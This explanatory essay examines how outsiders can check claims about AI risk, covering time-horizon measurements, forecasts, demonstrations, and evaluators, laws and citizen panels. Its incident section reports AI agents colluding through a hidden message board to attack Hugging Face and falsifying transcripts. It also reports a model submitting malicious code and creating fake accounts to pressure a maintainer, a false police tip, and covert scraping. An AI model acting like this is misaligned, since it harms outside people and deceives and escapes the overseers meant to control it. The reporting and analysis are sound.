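Even a steady doubling time would not mean that models improve at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth since March 2025 lies above that range, so it is probably better evidence of real improvement than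 some of the earlier growth.

Readers still have to take a company's word on whether it trained its model on the test tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks were public, so a developer could have done this. Without those tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the model was simply good at that type of work. METR keeps the other tasks private to prevent such training, but this also prevents readers from judging whether the tasks are good.

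The calculation also covers only tasks whose results a computer can check, so no calculation from METR's chart can show how far progress on such tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considers this the central question.

### What outsiders confirmed about three incidents

The best evidence that AI systems sometimes act against instructions is a set of incidents from the summer of 2026. Companies disclosed most of these incidents themselves, which raises the question of what anyone else was able to confirm.

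The break-in at Hugging Face has the strongest corroboration. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. It could have contradicted OpenAI about whether the break-in happened, and it had no obvious reason to invent it.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, records of what each agent wrote and did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about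 700 of them took part in the attack.

The investigation mainly covered one week in July. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they noted it.

They also depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, some of which were unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. METR takes no payment for such work, but it acknowledges that AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. That calls for some caution, though much less than a salary would.

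Other investigators relied less on the company. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had found OpenAI's agents on at least 12 more websites. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (Reuters, 2026) drew on six groups of independent investigators, and a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites. In October, the forensics company Asymmetric Security traced agents to the websites of 55 organisations, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). Most of the data the agents collected there was public.

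These totals count different things, so they aren't directly comparable. The smaller ones cover sites that agents used to pass messages, while Asymmetric counted sites from which agents took data between March and September. A forensics start-up does gain publicity from a dramatic finding, but several groups working separately found activity that OpenAI had not disclosed, so outsiders did more than repeat the company's account.

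Critics who reject the alarming interpretation still accept that the attack happened, which is useful corroboration because they would have liked to dismiss the story. In a PBS interview by Brangham and Norris, the AI researcher Gary Marcus blamed weak containment and monitoring at OpenAI, and described the systems as "fundamentally not actually that smart". In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) also treat the hacking incidents as security failures, and argue that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products.

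In a different incident, the outside body was running the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute is a government organisation that evaluates AI. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so the incident could also embarrass the institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

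Both organisations had something to lose from the story and they agree on its main points, so it is probably accurate. The institute also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. That makes a one-off accident less plausible. The institute says no harm resulted, but that claim would be stronger if it came from the maintainer.

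The evidence is weaker for the false tip to the police. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Their complaint suggests they accept that a tip arrived. But a police department cannot tell from a message on its website whether an AI model sent it, or what instructions the model had. The public has only Anthropic's word for those details. The company had little to gain by inventing the story, so it is reasonable to believe the outline but reserve judgement on the explanation.

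Incidents of this kind involve more than one developer. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in a May 2026 report, with information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Together, these sources are good evidence that AI systems sometimes act against instructions, but much weaker evidence that developers cannot prevent it, because Marcus may be right that OpenAI could have stopped its agents with ordinary precautions and did not take them.

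### Scoring forecasts that have come due

A forecast is easy to score if it names a measure, a date and a number. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes people within a few years, included several forecasts of this kind. One concerned SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, and the forecast was 85% by the end of August 2025. In August, a participant in the online discussion *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score was 75%. The score had risen 11 points instead of the predicted 21, so the forecast was right about the direction but overestimated the speed by a factor of about two.

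Another participant took the scenario's graph to mean that a model would have an 80% success rate on 4-hour tasks by the end of 2025. In February 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached that rate only on tasks of about an hour.

People who extended the existing trend made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In March 2025, METR found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a 1-hour horizon would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026, but the measured horizon was 27 hours. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* had already reported that several 2025 models were one to three months ahead of the seven-month trend.

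| Forecast | Predicted | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench, end of August 2025 | 85% | 75% | About half the expected gain |
| *AI 2027*: task length at 80% success, end of 2025 | 4 hours | Roughly 1 hour in February 2026 | Too high by a factor of about 4 |
| METR's seven-month trend, extended to November 2026 | 7 hours | 27 hours | Too low by a factor of about 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra: longest horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours in November | Not due until 31 December |

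These scores should make readers wary of both those who expected an explosion in 2025 and those who expected the old pace to continue.

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR and helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, forecast a horizon of 15 to 40 hours, with a 20% chance of a lower figure and a 20% chance of a higher one. In March, on Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure a horizon that long. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours in late November will become about 35 by the end of December, which would make her January forecast right and her March guess wrong.

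METR has changed its tasks since the March guess. That may be a fair defense of the guess, but it also makes the guess impossible to score cleanly. One good forecast is weak evidence of skill. A range that leaves out 20% at each end should contain the answer six times in ten, so a reader would need dozens of Cotra's ranges to know whether they are the right width.

Some admissions of error are useful even though nobody can score them. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by then. The actual figure was 2 hours 17 minutes. He had not committed to 8 hours, so this was not a failed forecast, but he described what very fast progress would have looked like and concluded that it had not happened, so readers can see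 how evidence changes his mind.

Vague forecasts let both sides claim to be right. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that events were several months ahead of *AI 2027*, because METR had found that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Twelve days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the scenario was wildly optimistic about AI. He calculated that its figure for the length of task AI can complete with 80% success was more than 110 times what OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. Both could be right, since Mowshowitz was measuring the speed of research and Naam the length of tasks. They would have had to agree on a measure in 2025 to settle who was closer.

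Even a threshold set in advance can leave room for argument. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's central estimate was about twice the earlier rate, but its range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, so the evidence allows either answer. A company could make such a threshold more checkable by naming in advance an outside body to decide when the company has crossed it.

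### Demonstrations that people can watch or repeat

A public demonstration lets people see evidence for themselves, but that evidence is weak unless the demonstration could have failed. When John Gummer gave his daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras in 1990, the event could not have shown that beef was dangerous, because any illness from mad cow disease would have taken years to appear. The same problem arises when a company shows a model refusing one harmful request, or when a campaigner plays a recording of one sinister reply.

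A teacher could run a better demonstration with any chatbot. The class might ask it to find the spelling mistake in a paragraph that contains none, and count how often it invents one. The pupils would write down their predictions first, run the test 20 times in fresh conversations, and report every result. Anyone who doubted the results could repeat the test. On a small, harmless scale, it resembles the Hugging Face case, where the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually ones that OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks.

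The class would learn about only one product on one day. If the chatbot never invented a mistake in 20 attempts, it could still do so up to about 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. The class would need about 300 clean attempts to rule out a rate above 1%.

Researchers can also invite people to repeat an analysis instead of a test. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so an outsider like ErnestScribbler could recalculate its trend. Far more people can see the result of such a check than could do it themselves.

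The website *The Hugging Face Incident* tells the story of the attack in plain language and links its claims to sources. A reader who follows the links can see when a headline goes further than its source. For example, the site states that some agents considered warning people about the attack and that none did. According to the note beneath, METR looked for a warning and could not find one, which is a weaker claim.

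It is uncertain how much demonstrations change people's minds. In Engagious's focus groups, an account of the Hugging Face attack seemed to persuade people more than a list of worried executives did, but there was no control group. A vivid demonstration may also persuade people of more than it shows. After watching a model lie in a test, a viewer may remember that "AI lies" and forget that the test was designed to elicit lying.

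### How often it happens

A staged test can prove that a behavior is possible. If a model deceives a tester once, it can deceive people, however many honest answers it also gives. But one case gives almost no information about how often the model deceives people in ordinary use.

The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. Mowshowitz (2026) was highly alarmed by the report, but also pointed out in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that most agents never found the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, however, more than 90% joined in.

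A company could truthfully say that over 96% of its agents took no part in the attack, and a campaigner that over 90% of those with the opportunity did take part. The low participation rate is more useful for estimating how often such an attack would start under the same conditions, and the high one for judging what happens once it has started. The high rate is more worrying because it suggests that agents' good behaviour depended largely on not coming across the others.

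People who present a demonstration can choose which example to show. Suppose a model does something alarming once in every 1,000 conversations. A team that runs 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and can then publish that transcript. A company can likewise publish only the tests its model passed. Readers can judge an example better if the report says how many attempts there were, who chose the example, and whether the researchers decided in advance what to count. Without these details, the example is still evidence that the behaviour is possible.

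### Evidence that nobody can publish in full

Some tests can't be safely shown to the public. A full demonstration that a model can help someone make a biological weapon would also teach the audience how to make one. Evaluators can instead publish what kind of ability they tested, how they scored it, how people without AI performed, and what result would have counted as safe. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators did the work properly, but they could see whether the test could realistically have found the model either safe or unsafe.

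Commercial secrecy causes a similar problem and is harder to justify, because the company asking for it also benefits from it. When METR assessed Anthropic, it kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended significantly on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot judge the missing evidence, but they know which conclusions depend on it and can trust those less. A report that left out the same material without saying so would deserve less trust, even though it would look more complete. Laws requiring disclosure could reduce how much companies can withhold.

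### Why waiting is not a test

Anyone can check most forecasts by waiting, but this doesn't work for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn that it was right. The years before a catastrophe might also look much the same to a worried expert and a sceptic. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade also expects, with 90% confidence, that the decade will pass safely.

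Waiting can still test the claims that lead to the conclusion if the two sides expect different things, but often they don't. Mowshowitz described the Hugging Face attack as "exactly what has been predicted" by people who fear a loss of control. But Marcus told PBS that he had co-written an article a year or two earlier warning that AI coding agents would be a "security nightmare". Mowshowitz expected trouble because he thinks AI systems are becoming dangerously capable, and Marcus because he thinks companies deploy unreliable software carelessly. Since both expected something like it, the attack is poor evidence for choosing between their views.

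Readers would learn more about whether carelessness explains the break-outs by seeing what happens after AI companies adopt the containment and monitoring that Marcus recommends. If more capable agents then stop breaking out, carelessness was probably the main problem, and the claim that developers cannot prevent such behaviour would look much weaker. If the break-outs continue despite good precautions, Marcus's explanation would look doubtful. For the result to count, someone outside the companies would have to confirm that the precautions were in place and that the companies had reported every break-out.

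## Who could check AI risk claims on the public's behalf?

Most people will never rerun METR's analysis or read a thousand transcripts of what AI agents did. They don't test their drinking water either, but they have some reason to trust it if an inspector who doesn't work for the water company tests it and can publish a bad result. Similar checks could give people reason to trust claims about AI. Most Americans say they want independent safety standards for AI, but it is less clear who should do the checking, though several kinds of institution already do some of it.

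| Who checks | Who pays | How they get access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators such as METR | Mostly donors | The company agrees | A report, sometimes with parts removed |
| Firms that an AI company hires | The AI company | The contract grants it | What the contract allows |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Usually the company agrees | Selected results |
| The International AI Safety Report | Mostly governments | Writers use published research | The whole report |
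| Regulators | Taxpayers | The law requires it | Company documents, often shortened |
| Mini-publics | Whoever commissions them | Organisers supply briefings and experts | Recommendations |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation tests an AI system it did not build. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators have mostly tested models remotely before release. An evaluator can learn a lot about a model that way, but not whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved on the company's own computers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because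 it wants to work inside AI companies, but the attack did happen during OpenAI's internal testing.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Later, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI for three weeks, and they also found new weaknesses. This is good evidence that outside evaluators are useful, because both companies had strong reasons to find the weaknesses themselves but hadn't.

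Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators to inspectors in other industries. In the United States, nobody may slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, and every nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, so a plant cannot replace them with friendlier ones. An AI company can choose friendlier evaluators, and it can invite them only when it expects a good result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes evaluators as dependent on the companies' goodwill. Researchers who test a model without an invitation may lose access to it or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

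Access is of little use to the public if evaluators cannot publish what they find. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic said in response that its established evaluators decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it removes confidential details without seeking to approve whole reports.

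The fear of leaks may be sincere, but a detail can be both a trade secret and something readers need to judge the risk. METR has obtained better terms than some of these. The four companies covered in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can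 tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

A more restrictive term bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, something no log records. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access.

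Payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but Accenture still has an incentive to keep a large customer happy.

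Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose using a common fund to separate the payer from the evaluator. Before starting, evaluators would record what they planned to test and what information they needed. A separate authority would settle disputes over access. If a company still withheld something important, the evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by hiding its records. Some of these researchers work for organisations that might gain from such a system, but the proposal addresses the conflict that Anthropic described.

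A common fund would not make evaluators socially independent. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of AI companies, who often know one another and think about risk in similar ways. Goldman's warning about experts with the same teachers also applies to them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed, as bank supervisors in the United States must.

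### Government institutes and a secret framework

Government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't need AI companies' money, but they still usually depend on the companies for access, and politicians can change their priorities. The UK institute published an account of the July test it supervised, in which a model attacked a real software project. A government body can therefore be willing to report incidents that embarrass it, though nothing guarantees that it will.

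The US government has kept its recent framework for testing AI models largely hidden from the public. In August 2026, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework, which covers testing the most advanced models before release. It would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to enforce the request. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

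Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few key documents. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions. It refused despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

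The public cannot tell whether officials are testing models carefully, so if a company announces that its model has been through the government's review, people have little reason to feel safer. Even if the test questions have to stay secret, the government could say which dangers the tests cover, who runs them and what happens when a model fails.

### What the climate panel learned from a mistake

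The International AI Safety Report assesses research that others have published. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides its secretariat. Anyone can read the whole report, which makes no policy recommendations. It can be no more reliable than its evidence, some of which comes from AI companies that choose what to publish. Bengio also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so a sceptic may wonder whether he is neutral. Experts nominated by many governments advise on the report, which partly addresses that concern.

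The obvious model is the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Its volunteer authors revise their drafts in response to comments from outside experts and governments, and the panel publishes the comments with the authors' replies. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which lets them weaken the wording but also makes the result harder for them to disown. The AI report's writers have the final say over its content, which prevents governments from weakening it but also makes it easier for them to ignore.

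The IPCC's best-known error was a claim in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if warming continued. The claim came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article rather than peer-reviewed research. In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that the claim was poorly supported. The claim appeared in one regional chapter but not in the summary for policymakers, and the panel's main conclusions did not depend on it.

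The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the council's report, found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. Having reviewers was not enough, because nobody made sure the authors answered them. The council recommended stronger powers for the editors who oversee review, clearer rules on sources that are not peer-reviewed, and a policy on conflicts of interest. Over the next two years, the IPCC adopted many of the recommendations, along with a procedure for correcting errors.

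The AI report covers a much faster-moving field, and much of its evidence is too new for peer review, so it will probably make a mistake of this kind eventually. Publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, as the IPCC does, would let outsiders see whether someone had raised the problem in time.

### What companies must disclose by law

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that build the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission's power to fine them for breaking these rules was due to start in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, explains how to comply. Companies that follow it report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. They give the Commission their full safety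 documents but have to publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public does not see the individual reports, though the state is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents.

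A published framework is useful even to people who never read it, because a journalist or a former employee can compare it with what the company did. But under such a law the company largely writes its own standard, and a vague standard is hard to violate. Also, often only the company knows that an incident has happened.

Illinois has gone further on outside checks. From 2028, its law SB 315 will require annual audits of large developers by financially independent auditors, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, but they won't necessarily judge whether its safety plan is good enough. Another California law, SB 813, lets evaluators apply for official recognition but does not require any company to hire them. No comparable federal requirement exists yet. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require an assessment every six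 months, while a separate draft from June would override some state laws.

### Employees who speak up

Employees may already have seen evidence that an evaluator might not know to ask for. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The next month, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

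SB 53 partly solves this problem by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer on another team who finds a problem, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper, would have to rely on other laws. EU whistleblower rules cover more kinds of worker and sometimes protect people who go to the press, but they apply to breaches of EU law, and a dangerous decision may not be one.

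Whistleblowers can be mistaken, some have a grudge, and most see only part of the company, so their word alone is often weak evidence. But they can tell a regulator which records to demand. This works badly if the regulator has no staff who can understand those records.

### Citizens chosen by lot

How much risk the public should accept depends on values as well as facts, so none of these institutions can answer that question. A mini-public could consider it. This is a small group of citizens, chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate before giving a judgement. Examples include citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and deliberative polls.

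Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that resembles the population in age, sex, education and region, and they often pay members for their time. Ideally, an advisory board with people from opposing sides approves the briefing material and the list of speakers. After questioning the speakers and deliberating, members vote or write recommendations. Random selection makes it hard for a lobbyist to fill the group with supporters, but people can decline the invitation, so those who are already interested in politics tend to be overrepresented.

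In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that both juries preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke. In hiring and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy. The juries were part of a project by Britain's data protection regulator, which later published guidance on explaining AI decisions.

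Taiwan offers the clearest example of a mini-public followed by a new law. In March 2024, its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people then met online to discuss deceptive content, including scam advertisements that used deepfakes. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has said that more than 85% of them agreed on the resulting measures. In July, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify their advertisers. However, few people defend scam advertisements, so the government might have acted without the meeting.

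Belgium held a panel of 60 randomly chosen people over three weekends in early 2024, while it chaired the meetings of EU ministers. The panel wrote recommendations on AI for the EU, but negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the main law, the previous December, so the recommendations came too late to influence it.

Deliberation can greatly change people's views, at least on other subjects. In 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought together 523 American voters for a weekend. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Because views can change this much, the choice of briefings and speakers is very important. In 2023, Meta commissioned a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in four countries. Researchers at Stanford University ran the poll,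 which is some protection, but Meta chose the subject and sells chatbots itself.

Governments can also ignore the results. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. When the members met again in early 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

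The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that asking citizens to accept a mini-public's conclusions is asking for blind deference. The members begin as a cross-section of the public, but they change their minds during deliberations that other citizens don't take part in. A person who wasn't there cannot tell whether they would have sided with the majority or the minority. If 70% of an assembly supported building more powerful AI, someone who cares unusually strongly about safety might have ended up among the other 30%.

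People seem willing to trust mini-publics to some extent. In 2004, an assembly of 160 people in British Columbia, Canada, recommended a new voting system. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% required. Surveys by Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and their colleagues found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, partly because its members were ordinary citizens. But when the province voted on the same system again in 2009, only 39% supported it. Other things had changed by then, but trust in an assembly may fade soon after people stop hearing about it.

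Oregon's method answers Lafont better because voters receive the panel's reasons. A panel of about 24 voters studies a proposed law and writes a page for the official voters' guide. In 2010, 21 of the 24 panelists opposed a proposal for longer mandatory prison sentences. In an experiment by John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and their colleagues, about two-thirds of voters who had not seen the panel's page supported the proposal, compared with about 40% of those who had read it. The proposal still passed, and many voters had probably never read the page.

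A mini-public on AI could use the same format to say how much risk its members would accept for faster medical research, and which arguments persuaded them. It could not find out whether a model is hiding something. Its members would also have to rely on the same divided experts as everyone else, so their estimate of the chance of extinction would deserve little extra weight.

### Who checks the checkers?

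Each of these checkers needs checking too. Someone who trusts METR's report on OpenAI has to trust METR, and a body that licensed METR would have to be competent and honest. Adding another layer of supervision only moves the problem to the new supervisor, just as a patient who asks the family doctor to recommend a cardiologist has to trust the family doctor's judgment.

Several rival checkers are more useful than one because they can catch one another's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team could explore every useful test. Each company would gain commercially from finding a fault in the other's product. However, two rivals might go easy on each other to avoid retaliation, and neither gains from a finding that makes the public distrust the whole industry. Evaluators funded from outside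 the industry are better placed to report such findings.

Rival evaluators add much less protection when they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. If they work in completely different ways, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. Now suppose 20% of serious faults are invisible to all three because they learned the same methods and receive the same records from the company. If each independently misses 12.5% of the remaining faults, its overall miss rate is still 30%, but the chance that all three miss a fault rises to just over 20%. Hiring ten more evaluators of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

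More checkers will also raise more false alarms, and some checkers will want attention, so a report is worth more if a second group can test it. If a nonprofit, a government institute and a competitor each examine a system using their own methods and publish their disagreements, the company that built it would find it much harder to mislead all three than to mislead a single evaluator it pays. The public would still have to trust that the three had not all missed the same thing.
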